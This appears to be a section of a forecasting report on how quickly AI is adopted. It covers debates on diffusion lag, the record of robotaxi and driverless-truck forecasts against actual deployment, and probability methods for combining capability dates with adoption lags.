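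More releases don't necessarily mean more use. New apps have become more common on most of the four large app stores and software sites in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves, which could provide much of the benefit.

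About nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected productivity to rise by an average of 1.4% and employment to fall by 0.7%.

### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because organisations change slowly and need evidence that a tool is safe. Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* gives the example of software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. AI had long been able to transcribe speech, but the software sometimes invented content, and medical and technical experts had to work together to fix it. Hospitals still have to meet privacy rules, fit the software into their routines and train clinicians.

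Tests before deployment don't always reveal a tool's problems. Second Thoughts quotes Narayanan and Kapoor on a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alarms. A hospital that knows this has good reason to start with a small trial.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *My AI Opinions* that AI could do much of the work of its own adoption. Computers spread slowly partly because companies needed IT departments, security experts and special software to use them. An AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs could handle all of this itself. The day after a company signed a contract, the AI would start connecting itself to the company's systems and planning how to train the staff.

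Both sides also compare AI with the PC. Alexander estimates that PCs took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, and says that AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. By one comparison, the share of American adults using generative AI within two years was twice the share using PCs within three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a PC was expensive and that many people who count as AI users hardly use it. They think AI may have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use.

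The disagreement partly depends on which steps take up the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital needs 12 months to connect a new system and train staff, then 6 months to try it on real patients, then 12 months to get approval. If AI does the first step ten times as fast, the total falls from 30 months to about 19. A sepsis trial would still have to wait for patients to develop sepsis, however intelligent the AI is. Alexander's argument is therefore stronger for a marketing agency than for a hospital.

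Alexander accepts that regulation is a very strong counter-argument, but replies that it delayed even Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years, and that success in jobs that need no permission would help AI win permission elsewhere. Second Thoughts adds that start-ups might ignore cautious rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, and take customers from slower competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect liability, customers' preferences and the risk of a backlash to restrain such firms too. They also point out that much of an organisation's knowledge isn't written down, so an AI can't learn it from the files.

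Some resistance comes from workers rather than technical problems. In a survey that Lichtenberg cites, 29% of knowledge workers admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The survey comes from two firms that profit from AI adoption, so the number may be unreliable, but it would be hard for an AI to win over staff who expect it to replace them.

If AI could stand in for an IT department, small firms should catch up with large ones. So far the gap has widened. OECD figures reported by Nairametrics show that the difference in AI use between firms with at least 250 employees and firms with fewer than 50 grew from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap would also widen before it closed if small firms were following the same S-curve as large ones, only later. The evidence against Alexander would be strong if AI became good enough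 to install itself and the gap still stayed wide after use at large firms levelled off.

In early autumn 2026, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all firms. Strict regulation evidently doesn't keep AI out of these businesses altogether. But the Census question covers AI use in any business function, so it includes a clinic that uses AI only for its newsletter, and the figures don't show whether AI is involved in treating patients.

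OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* tests whether better models lead to more use. From April to November 2026, requests to its most advanced models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. Across 19 kinds of department, use of advanced models tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more at the department's tasks. The correlation was 0.34, so capability gains accounted for about 12% of the variation in growth. With only 19 kinds of department, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. The customers studied had already dealt with contracts and installation.

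Researchers could get closer to an answer by randomly assigning similar firms to have either an AI agent or human consultants install the same system, then measuring the time from signing the contract until staff use it in a tenth of their work hours. If the firms with the AI agent reached that level in weeks and the others took a year, Alexander would be right about the main obstacle for firms of that kind. If both groups took a year, something other than installation must be causing the delay.

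Today's adoption data can't refute Alexander, because he is talking about an AI that can do nearly all knowledge work, and the models in Hong's test fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. But his argument gives no reason to expect rapid adoption of the less capable systems that come before such an AI.

### Inside AI laboratories

Most causes of delay hardly apply when an AI company uses its own models for research. Its staff can use a model before the public can, without negotiating a contract or paying list prices. They write the software that connects it to their work, and no regulator has to approve each experiment. Researchers can test much of the model's work by running the code, and a mistake often wastes only some computing time. The company's researchers could therefore be using a new capability regularly within days, while hospitals might take years. The company must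 still decide to allow use, and it may restrict its own staff if it distrusts the model.

Rapid adoption of AI doesn't guarantee equally rapid research. Someone has to choose experiments, find computing power for them and judge the results, and these steps can delay research just as code review can delay software. In AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress that Second Thoughts discusses, AI researchers avoid some of this delay by watching experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be exceptionally good at choosing research directions.

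If AI speeds up research, capabilities could arrive earlier without hospitals or factories reorganising any faster. Suppose a capability arrives in 2031 instead of 2035, and is used in half of the relevant work hours by 2043 instead of 2045. The lag between them grows from ten years to twelve. A forecaster who moved the capability date forward but kept the ten-year lag would predict that level of use in 2041, two years too early.

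## Self-driving vehicles: forecasts compared with what happened

Companies and experts have predicted dates for self-driving milestones since about 2012. Many of those dates have passed, so self-driving vehicles are the best available check on forecasts about AI that needs a physical body. Robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and driverless trucks haul freight between depots. Waymo, which began as a Google project, leads in robotaxis. Pittsburgh-based Aurora runs driverless trucks across the southern United States.

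### From demonstration to service

| Stage | Robotaxis | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | October 2015: a Google car takes a blind man through Austin alone | October 2016: a truck from the start-up Otto hauls beer across Colorado while its driver sits in the sleeper cabin |
| First trips with nobody at the wheel or in reserve | 2019: Waymo, for selected customers near Phoenix | December 2021: TuSimple, 80 miles in Arizona |
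| First paid service | Near Phoenix, in December 2018 with safety drivers and in October 2020 without | April 2025: Aurora, between Dallas and Houston |
| Several cities or routes | Three cities by the end of 2024, 15 markets by December 2026 | Several southern routes in 2026 |
| Share of US driving | About 0.006% of all vehicle miles | About 0.003% of tractor-trailer miles (Aurora only) |

The shares in the last row are rough estimates. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, while Americans drive some 3.3 trillion miles a year. Aurora had $3 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026). 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports that the company aims to charge at least $2 a mile for hauling freight.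 At $2 a mile, it would have driven about 1.5 million miles that quarter, compared with nearly 50 billion for all American tractor-trailers in a quarter.

Robotaxis took five years to get from the first demonstration to a paid driverless service open to the public, and trucks took eight and a half. Neither company behind the early truck demonstrations launched such a service. Uber, which had bought Otto, gave up on self-driving trucks in 2018, and TuSimple wound down its American business in 2023. Aurora is no longer the only operator, since Volvo and its partners have launched a service in Texas (FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026)).

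Waymo has grown quickly from a small base. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* gives about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 early in 2026. If miles also grew tenfold every two years, Waymo would reach 1% of American driving in about four and a half years. But growth may already be uneven. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses the state regulator's data to show a sluggish summer followed by a record 1,528,823 rides in September. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state carried no passenger. (Human ride-hailing drivers also drive empty for almost 40% of their miles, by a Californian estimate for 2018.)

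Even counts of cities differ between sources. When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported 14 cities, while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reported 13 metropolitan areas. A forecasting question about "cities with robotaxis" would need to list the places that count as separate cities.

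### What companies and analysts predicted

The forecasts below are among the best known of their time, and they concern different events.

| Who and when | Forecast | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | One can count "on one hand the number of years until ordinary people can experience this" | Deployment | October 2020, about three years late |
| Ford, 2016 | "Fully Autonomous Vehicle for Ride Sharing in 2021" | Deployment | Never; the venture Ford backed closed in 2022 |
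| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla will drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch" | Demonstration | Tesla missed the deadline |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Self-driving fleets "will account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | Adoption | Nowhere near, in 2021 or since |
| RethinkX, a think tank, 2017 | By 2030, self-driving fleets will serve "95% of U.S. passenger miles traveled" | Adoption | Still open; the share of vehicle miles is about 0.006% |
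| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Deployment on a huge scale | None in 2020 |

Brin's forecast missed by about three years, a fairly small error for a prediction made before anyone had ridden in a driverless car. Some would call it correct, because Waymo began carrying members of the public in 2017 with a safety driver on board. Forecasts of how widely self-driving cars would be used were much less accurate. Lyft provided 828 million rides in 2024, so the majority that Zimmer forecast would have been more than 414 million. Five years after his deadline, Waymo provides about 26 million rides a year, about a sixteenth of that number.

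Ford's forecast failed in a different way, in that another company did run a driverless ride service in 2021, but Ford did not. A forecast that a particular company will succeed has to include the chance that it runs out of money or gives up, as most of the early contenders did.

These forecasts may be famous because they were wrong. A larger collection gives the same impression, though. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reproduces twenty predictions that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had a deadline of 2025 or earlier, and by his count none had come true, even late. (He picked the list to illustrate hype, so it isn't a random sample either.)

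Companies have predicted their own next steps much better. At the end of 2025 Waymo promised to open in five more American cities during 2026, doubling its total to ten. It opened in all five and several others. A company that has hired the staff and ordered the cars knows a good deal about the coming year, though its executives may be little better than anyone else at predicting the next decade.

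### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score it every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) recalls that he made the list in response to fears among the press and public, including that truck driving jobs were "about to disappear". He gave separate dates for the first limited self-driving service, a service in ten cities and one in fifty, because he thinks research, hype, deployment and economic change move at different speeds.

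| Prediction from 2018 | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo near Phoenix in October 2020, if suburbs count |
| Such services in ten major US cities, with cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Five cities at the end of 2025 and more than ten in 2026, but without the dual use |
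| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 15 markets in December 2026 |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city between any two addresses in its area | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco, 2024 |

Brooks got the last one badly wrong. Waymo's San Francisco service came, in his words, "8 years earlier than I predicted". He adds that it isn't quite what he had in mind, since people at Waymo help the cars remotely and the cars don't always stop where a human driver would. Passengers probably don't care about these differences, but investors should care about the remote help because it adds to Waymo's costs.

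He also seems to have underestimated the pace of expansion. In January 2026 he thought it unlikely that Waymo would reach 50 cities before 2028, because he expected it to have ten by the end of 2026 and it would then have to quintuple that number in a year. From 15 markets it would have to more than triple, which is still a lot for one year. The wording could also matter, because Waymo's Phoenix market includes Mesa and Chandler, which are among the 100 biggest American cities.

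Brooks's record looks better than it would if he had named a single year for each event. A prediction of "no earlier than 2021" is wrong only if the event happens before 2021, so it is right even if the event never happens. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. That is about to prove correct, yet in January 2025 he called himself "way too optimistic" because the share had been only 8.9% in the third quarter of 2024. One of his few predictions about vehicles with both an earliest and a latest date is that some major city will ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031.

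Brooks's score also depends on how "driverless" is defined. He doesn't accept that San Francisco had a driverless service in 2023, because Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time. By that standard, nobody has a driverless taxi service today. The looser meaning, that there is no driver in the car, is more useful to a passenger or a taxi driver. A forecast of cost depends on how many cars one remote worker can look after, which Waymo doesn't publish.

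### What held the vehicles back

Nobody can say how many years each obstacle cost, but places and companies that differed in one respect give some clues.

The law explains the location of driverless services better than their late arrival. New York's traffic law has long required a driver to keep a hand on the wheel, and New York City has no robotaxi service. Seven of Waymo's 15 markets are in Texas and Florida, which have permissive state laws. Driverless trucking also started in Texas, while California still banned heavy driverless trucks from its roads. But Texas legalised driverless cars in 2017, and Waymo did not open in Austin until 2025. In Arizona, where the law was no obstacle either, Waymo had about 400 cars almost five years after its public launch, according to an estimate Brooks cites. Scott Alexander's guess that regulation delayed Waymo by about five years is hard to reconcile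 with what happened in Texas and Arizona.

Waymo's first ten cities rarely or never get more than a dusting of snow, so either snow or the law could explain why its cars are absent from Boston and New York. If the cars run through a winter in Denver, snow becomes a less likely explanation and the law a more likely one.

Rare situations probably caused the most delay in states where driverless cars were legal, because a company can fix each one in software but new ones keep appearing. Brooks describes an empty Waymo that came down his steep street towards a delivery truck with a long pallet hanging out of the back. The car tried to squeeze past three times, and each time he stopped it by walking towards it. It eventually turned round, probably with remote help. Brooks says any human driver would have understood the situation.

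A rare situation can also affect a whole fleet at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. So many requests came in at once that waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo had designed the check for a smaller fleet, and it had worked well at that size. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a fleet of 1,000 cars normally sends one request per car per hour, and that each takes a minute to answer. Seventeen people can handle them. If every car meets a dark light every five minutes and sends a request each time, the company needs 200 people.

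Human help is also one reason removing the driver saves less than a driver's wage. Waymo pays gig workers around $20 to close a door that a passenger left open, and other staff clean and charge the cars. Waymo also has to prepare each new area separately. Throughout 2025, people drove its cars along the peninsula south of San Francisco before driverless service opened there in November. Its plans for Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028 also begin with human drivers who map the streets. The cars need depots too, and every additional passenger at rush hour needs another car.

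Truck makers and parts suppliers can also delay deployment. Weeks after Aurora's launch in 2025, Paccar, which made its trucks, asked for a person in the driver's seat again because the trucks contained prototype parts, although Aurora thought this unnecessary. Aurora launched its second generation of driverless trucks in July 2026, using another manufacturer's vehicles. The company that equips them aimed to be equipping 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026)). Late hardware and quality checks then slowed assembly, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026), an article for investors.

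The clearest comparison for the effect of an accident comes from San Francisco, where Cruise and Waymo both ran robotaxis under the same rules in 2023. That October, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then dragged her along the road. Cruise did not fully disclose what had happened, and California suspended its permit. Its owner, General Motors, shut the service down in December 2024, while Waymo expanded. The technology, the city and the public were similar, so the accident and Cruise's handling of it must explain much of the difference.

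The episode also misled sceptics, because one company's failure was poor evidence of what the technology could do. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, January 2024) said that doubters had been "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets for blocking traffic, hindering emergency crews and injuring people. Within a year, Waymo was running robotaxis in three cities.

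Regulators can also restrict a service after it has started, and one state's restrictions can affect service in other states. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day one tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that the company suspended freeway rides in every market that had them, including Arizona, Texas and Florida.

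### Crashes compared with human drivers

According to Waymo's own figures, reported by El Español, its cars drove 271.3 million miles in five cities up to June 2026 and had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles. Waymo calculates from police data that human drivers in the same areas have 3.77. By this comparison, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer such crashes, about 180 where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The difference was largest at junctions, where the cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of an expected 404.

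Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison group includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers. A sober, attentive person in a new car would do better than 3.77, so the figures are stronger evidence for replacing average drivers than good ones. The company did the analysis itself and left out its newer cities.

Waymo's data provide even less evidence about deaths. About 1.25 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so at the national average one would expect only three or four deaths over Waymo's whole distance. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but that category consists mostly of injuries.

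The regulator banned them from freeways despite their good average safety record, because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, which most human drivers avoid. Crash rates alone are therefore not enough to forecast whether self-driving cars will be permitted, because officials and the public also react to mistakes that human drivers rarely make.

### Truck drivers

In 2016, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do a truck driver's job by 2027 (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). The estimates ranged from 10 years among researchers who had studied in Asia to 13 among those who had studied in Europe. Like the survey's other questions, this one was about capability.

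By 2022 the forecast for truck drivers had moved later. It then hardly changed in 2023, although ChatGPT had come out in between. Among respondents who named years, Grace and colleagues found that it shifted by less than two months, while the forecast for AI researchers' own jobs moved earlier by about 22 years. Respondents evidently didn't think that better language models would bring driverless trucks much closer.

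With a year to go, the truck-driving milestone looks unlikely to be met on time. Aurora's trucks drive chosen highway routes in mostly warm states, while human truck drivers also handle snow, city streets and crowded loading yards, and often secure the load. Missing the 2027 date wouldn't prove the researchers wrong, because they gave the milestone only a 50% chance of being met by then.

The cost condition may be closer to being met. Starting in 2027, Aurora wants customers to buy their own trucks and pay at least $0.85 a mile for the driving system. Drivers' pay and benefits came to about $1 a mile in 2024, according to the American Transportation Research Institute. Driverless trucks can also run longer without stopping for a driver to rest. Aurora planned to have 200 of them by the end of 2026, with revenue of about $80 million a year. At $2 a mile, each would cover 200,000 miles a year,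 around twice what one long-haul driver manages. It is unclear whether $0.85 a mile would cover Aurora's costs. The company lost $234 million in the third quarter, mostly because it is still developing the product.

Brooks was responding to the fear that self-driving vehicles would take jobs, which has not come true. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers in 2016 and about 2 million in 2023. In December 2016, White House economists estimated that self-driving vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs, including most of those in heavy trucking. They estimated how many jobs were exposed and gave no date, so the rise in employment doesn't contradict them.

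Aurora's 200 trucks could replace at most about 400 of the 2 million drivers, or 0.02%. Doing half of the drivers' work would require about 500,000 trucks. If factories built 1,000 in 2027 and doubled their output every year, the total would pass 500,000 in 2035. Orders do not yet suggest such growth. Hirschbach, one of Aurora's largest customers, plans to add 500 trucks over 2027 and 2028, but the agreement isn't yet a firm contract.

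### What carries over to software

Much of the delay came from having to build cars, map cities and rent depots, none of which a chatbot needs to reach new users. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults less than two years after ChatGPT's launch, whereas Waymo took six years to expand from the Phoenix suburbs to 15 markets. A forecaster who applied the robotaxi timetable to office software would greatly underestimate how fast its use would spread.

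Software also allows more time than driving does to deal with mistakes. A program that drafts letters can pass a difficult one to a person and wait until morning for an answer, which is impossible for a car at 60 miles an hour. A company can therefore use the program profitably at an error rate that would be intolerable on a road. This advantage disappears when software acts alone and nobody can undo the result, for example when it sends payments or prescribes drugs.

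The difficulty with rare situations does apply to other software. A program that handles 99% of insurance claims may still need people for the rest, and the last 1% may take longer to automate than the other 99%. Software failures can also spread more widely than the one in San Francisco, because thousands of companies may use the same model and hit the same problem on the same day. If they all send their difficult cases to a small group of human checkers, the cases will pile up as Waymo's requests did.

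Medical software is also subject to vetoes. A hospital's diagnostic program could lose its permission after one alarming error even if it performs better than doctors on average, and its maker might then withdraw it in other countries too. The time Waymo spent on rare cases and permits, but not on cars and depots, is therefore a reasonable starting point for forecasting autonomous medical software. Waymo worked on all of these problems at once, so its record doesn't show how much time each one took.

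## Combining the parts into one dated forecast

A forecaster who has estimated capability, cost, legal permission, public acceptance and the speed of adoption still has to combine these estimates into one date. The method depends on whether the steps happen in sequence or in parallel, and on whether an early date for one makes early dates for the others more likely.

### McKinsey's five factors

*A Future That Works* (McKinsey Global Institute, 2017) combined all these parts in one model. It estimated that half the time people worldwide spend on their current work activities would be automated by about 2055, give or take 20 years.

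CPA Canada's *Harnessing automation for the future* summarises the model's five factors, which enter in roughly this order:

| Factor | What it covers | What it does in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | Inventing the technology and adapting it to a specific use | Sets the earliest date for each activity |
| Cost | Developing and installing the machine | Falls until the machine is worth buying |
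| Labour market | Wages and the supply of workers, which differ between countries | Sets the cost that the machine has to beat |
| Benefits | Higher output and better quality, besides the wages saved | Add to the case for buying |
| Regulatory and social acceptance | Laws and the attitudes of workers and customers | Slows the spread after the first purchases |

Adoption begins in a country once the machine costs no more than the workers there. It then follows an S-curve, whose speed the institute based on earlier technologies that took between about eight and 28 years to go from commercial availability to nearly full adoption. The model has no separate date for regulation, which affects only how steep the curve is. A ban therefore only slows adoption in the model, although most bans block it.

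According to the World Economic Forum (2023), McKinsey had also estimated that technology could automate half of the time employees spend working. On these estimates, machines could already have done half of the work in 2017 if someone had adapted them to it, but they would not actually be doing half of it until 2055.

The institute set every uncertain input to its fast end for the early scenario, 2035, and to its slow end for the late one, 2075. The year 2055 is the midpoint, and the "20 years" is the distance from it to either end, not a margin of error in the usual sense. Nobody calculated how likely any of these dates is. Both ends of the range are very unlikely if the inputs are independent, because all of them would have to be fast, or all of them slow, by coincidence. The ends are more plausible if the inputs tend to be fast or slow together.

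The range in McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in 2023, is 2030 to 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. The early date had moved by five years, the midpoint by ten and the late date by fifteen. (The news site OODA Loop gives the earlier midpoint as 2053, which would make the shift eight years. McKinsey calls it "roughly a decade".)

The change came from technical feasibility. Language models understand ordinary language much better than older software did, and activities that need this ability take up a quarter of all working time. According to CPA Canada, the most automatable activities in 2017 were predictable physical work (81%) and data processing (69%). The 2023 revision mainly affected better-paid office work. The adoption date therefore moved by a decade because of new information about capability, but a reader who saw only the two midpoints might have thought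 that companies had become quicker to adopt.

McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* (2025) estimates that about 70% of today's skills apply to both automatable and non-automatable work, so automating half of all activities by 2045 would not make half of people's skills useless.

### Adding a lag to a capability date

Scenarios like McKinsey's leave out probabilities, but it doesn't take much arithmetic to include them. Suppose a forecaster thinks that robots will be able to do all the work in a commercial laundry in 2028 (30%), 2034 (40%) or 2045 (30%). The lag from that capability to robots doing half of the hours in laundries is 3 years (30%), 10 years (40%) or 20 years (30%). All these figures are invented. If the lag doesn't depend on the capability date, each combination has a probability equal to the product of its two parts:

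| | Lag of 3 years (30%) | Lag of 10 years (40%) | Lag of 20 years (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability in 2028 (30%)** | 2031 (9%) | 2038 (12%) | 2048 (9%) |
| **Capability in 2034 (40%)** | 2037 (12%) | 2044 (16%) | 2054 (12%) |
| **Capability in 2045 (30%)** | 2048 (9%) | 2055 (12%) | 2065 (9%) |

The chance of capability by 2040 is 70%. Adoption by 2040 happens in only three of the nine cells, with a combined probability of 9 + 12 + 12 = 33%. Treating the 70% as a forecast of adoption would overestimate it by about a factor of two.

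The median adoption date is 2048, four years later than the sum of the median capability date (2034) and the median lag (10 years). The probability of adoption is 49% by 2044 and passes 50% only in 2048. The example exaggerates the difference, because a forecast with probability on every year wouldn't stay at 49% for four years. Medians don't generally add up, but averages always do, so the average capability date of mid-2035 and the average lag of 10.9 years give an average adoption date in 2046.

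The calculation assumed that the capability date and the lag are independent, which may well be wrong. Two extreme alternatives keep the same probabilities for each part. In one, the lag is longest when the capability comes earliest and shortest when it comes latest. The other reverses this pairing.

| How dates and lags go together | Adoption by 2035 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2060 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
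| Independent | 9% | 33% | 67% | 91% | 2048 |
| Early capability with long lag | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 2048 |
| Early capability with short lag | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% | 2044 |

The average adoption date is the same in all three rows, but the spread is very different. Adoption comes between 2044 and 2048 in the second row and between 2031 and 2065 in the third. Forecasters who agree on every probability for capability and for the lag would still give a college three different answers about whether a course for laundry workers will be useful in 2035.

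If robots become capable early, the lag before adoption could be longer or shorter. Factories, insurers and legislators would have had 17 fewer years to prepare if capable robots came in 2028 rather than 2045, so the lag could be longer. But early capability may also be a sign of something that shortens the lag, such as heavy investment in robots, or AI that is good at engineering and can make the robots cheaper as well as more skilful.

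A forecaster can estimate the lag separately for each capability date without settling this in general. For example, they can ask, "If laundry robots were ready in 2028, how long would it take until they did half of the hours?" and then ask the same question for 2045.

### Scott Alexander's two forecasts

Few forecasters publish probabilities for both parts, but Scott Alexander does in *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His "diffusion gap" is the time from AGI's arrival until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs.

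| Probability | AGI by | Diffusion gap shorter than |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2027 | 3 years |
| 50% | 2034 | 10 years |
| 75% | 2045 | no figure |

He gives no 75% figure for the gap because he thinks other changes would by then have made the idea of diffusion obsolete. That is reasonable for his purposes, but it means his numbers don't determine a median adoption date. Half of his probability is on gaps of ten years or more, and anyone who wants a date has to estimate how long those gaps would be.

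Suppose the missing figure is 20 years and the probability is spread evenly between the published points. If the gap is independent of the AGI date, the chance that AI does half of knowledge-work jobs is about 8% by 2030 and 38% by 2044, and it reaches 50% around 2050. If early AGI always comes with a short gap, adding the two columns of the table gives 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2044. Adding his medians is correct in this one special case. If early AGI always comes with a long gap, adoption before the late 2030s is practically impossible.

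Alexander doesn't say whether early AGI and short gaps go together, but his reasons suggest that they do. His main argument for early AGI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. He uses the same argument for a short "superhuman gap", the time from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He also thinks that such AI could organise its own adoption. If self-improvement works well, then, AGI should come early and the diffusion gap should be short.

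Regulation weakens this connection. Alexander attributes almost all of the probability of gaps longer than ten years to regulation, and a law can delay an early AGI as easily as a late one. A legislature surprised by AGI might even react more harshly. His median therefore seems to fall somewhere between 2044 and 2050, given the assumed 20 years.

He gives the superhuman gap a 50% chance of being under four years and a 75% chance of being under ten. He concludes that in most timelines superhuman AI will arrive before AGI has finished spreading, because the four-year median is shorter than his ten-year median for that spread. A shorter median doesn't guarantee this, but if the two gaps are independent, the same kind of calculation gives it a probability of about 65%. In those cases, the AI that does half of the work could be much better than the first AGI.

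### When everything has to be ready

A lag is appropriate only for steps that come one after another. Often a milestone needs several things that people work on at the same time, and it happens when the last one is ready.

The general AI question on Metaculus, with its four tests, has this form. So does a household robot that has to fold laundry, load a dishwasher, climb stairs and get through a whole day without human help. Again with invented figures, and assuming independence:

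| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folds laundry | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Loads a dishwasher | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Climbs stairs | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Works a whole day without help | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| **All four** | 2% | 31% | 70% |

Three of the abilities each have at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and the one expected to take longest has a 50% chance by 2035. The complete robot doesn't reach 50% until about 2037 or 2038, because any of the other three could still arrive last.

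The table also shows which news should change the forecast most. If a company proved that folding would be solved by 2035, the chance of a complete robot by then would rise from 31% to 36%. The same certainty about working without help would raise it to 61%. A log of how often somebody had to step in is therefore much more informative about this milestone than videos of robots folding shirts.

The chance of having all four abilities by 2035 can't exceed 50%, the chance of having the slowest one by then. It could be that high if one breakthrough in robot control would solve all four problems, because the abilities would then not be independent.

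Adding delays that overlap makes a forecast too late. Suppose a driverless lorry is technically ready in 2032, becomes legal in 2035 and becomes cheaper than a driver in 2036, and that use then takes eight years to reach half of freight miles. That happens in 2044. A forecaster who starts at 2032 and adds three years for the law, four for the price and eight for the spread gets 2047, because this counts the three years from 2032 to 2035 twice. Treating delays as overlapping when one has to follow the other makes the forecast too early. This could happen if regulators won't start their trials until the lorry is cheap enough for someone to apply for a permit.

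### The trouble with multiplying many steps

Multiplying probabilities, as in the last table, can go wrong when the list of steps gets long. Suppose adoption by 2040 needs capability, a low price, permission, acceptance and a fast spread. The product is 17% if each of the five has a probability of 70%, but 59% if each has a probability of 90%. Whether adoption looks unlikely or likely therefore depends on differences that most people would struggle to judge, such as whether they are 70% or 90% sure that customers will accept a robot.

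Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls one form of this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster can make nearly any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. His standard example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. At 50% each, Trump's chance of surviving all six was about 2%, but he won the nomination.

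Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes when they reason like this. They are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%. They don't fully imagine how the world would look if the earlier stages had happened. And they overlook other ways to reach the same result. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* adds that the method is persuasive because moderate probabilities sound reasonable, so nobody notices that each one is slightly too low.

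*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, illustrates the danger. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, including cheap computing, cheap robots and the absence of a war or regulation that derails progress. The result was 0.4%, which corresponds to an average of about 58% per step. With an average of 80%, it would have been 11%, or 27 times as high. Their conclusion could still be right, but it depends heavily on whether they set the probabilities too low at each step.

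Defenders of the method reply that there is nothing wrong with the multiplication itself. For three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B),

and this is a rule of probability, not an opinion. It gives the right answer if every stage is really necessary and every probability takes the earlier stages into account. On this view, critics should point to the stage that is optional or the number that is too low, rather than reject a forecast because it has many stages.

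That reply is correct, but it makes the method sound easier than it is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new robot can cope with kitchens it has never seen. If it can, it will succeed in all ten test homes, and if it can't, it will fail in all of them. The chance of ten successes is therefore 50%, but someone who multiplies ten 50% chances together gets 0.1%. The mistake is obvious with ten kitchens but harder to spot with price, law and acceptance. Once a robot works well and costs less than staff, companies have a reason to lobby for permission, and customers have probably seen one somewhere, so the last three steps should get higher probabilities than they would in isolation.

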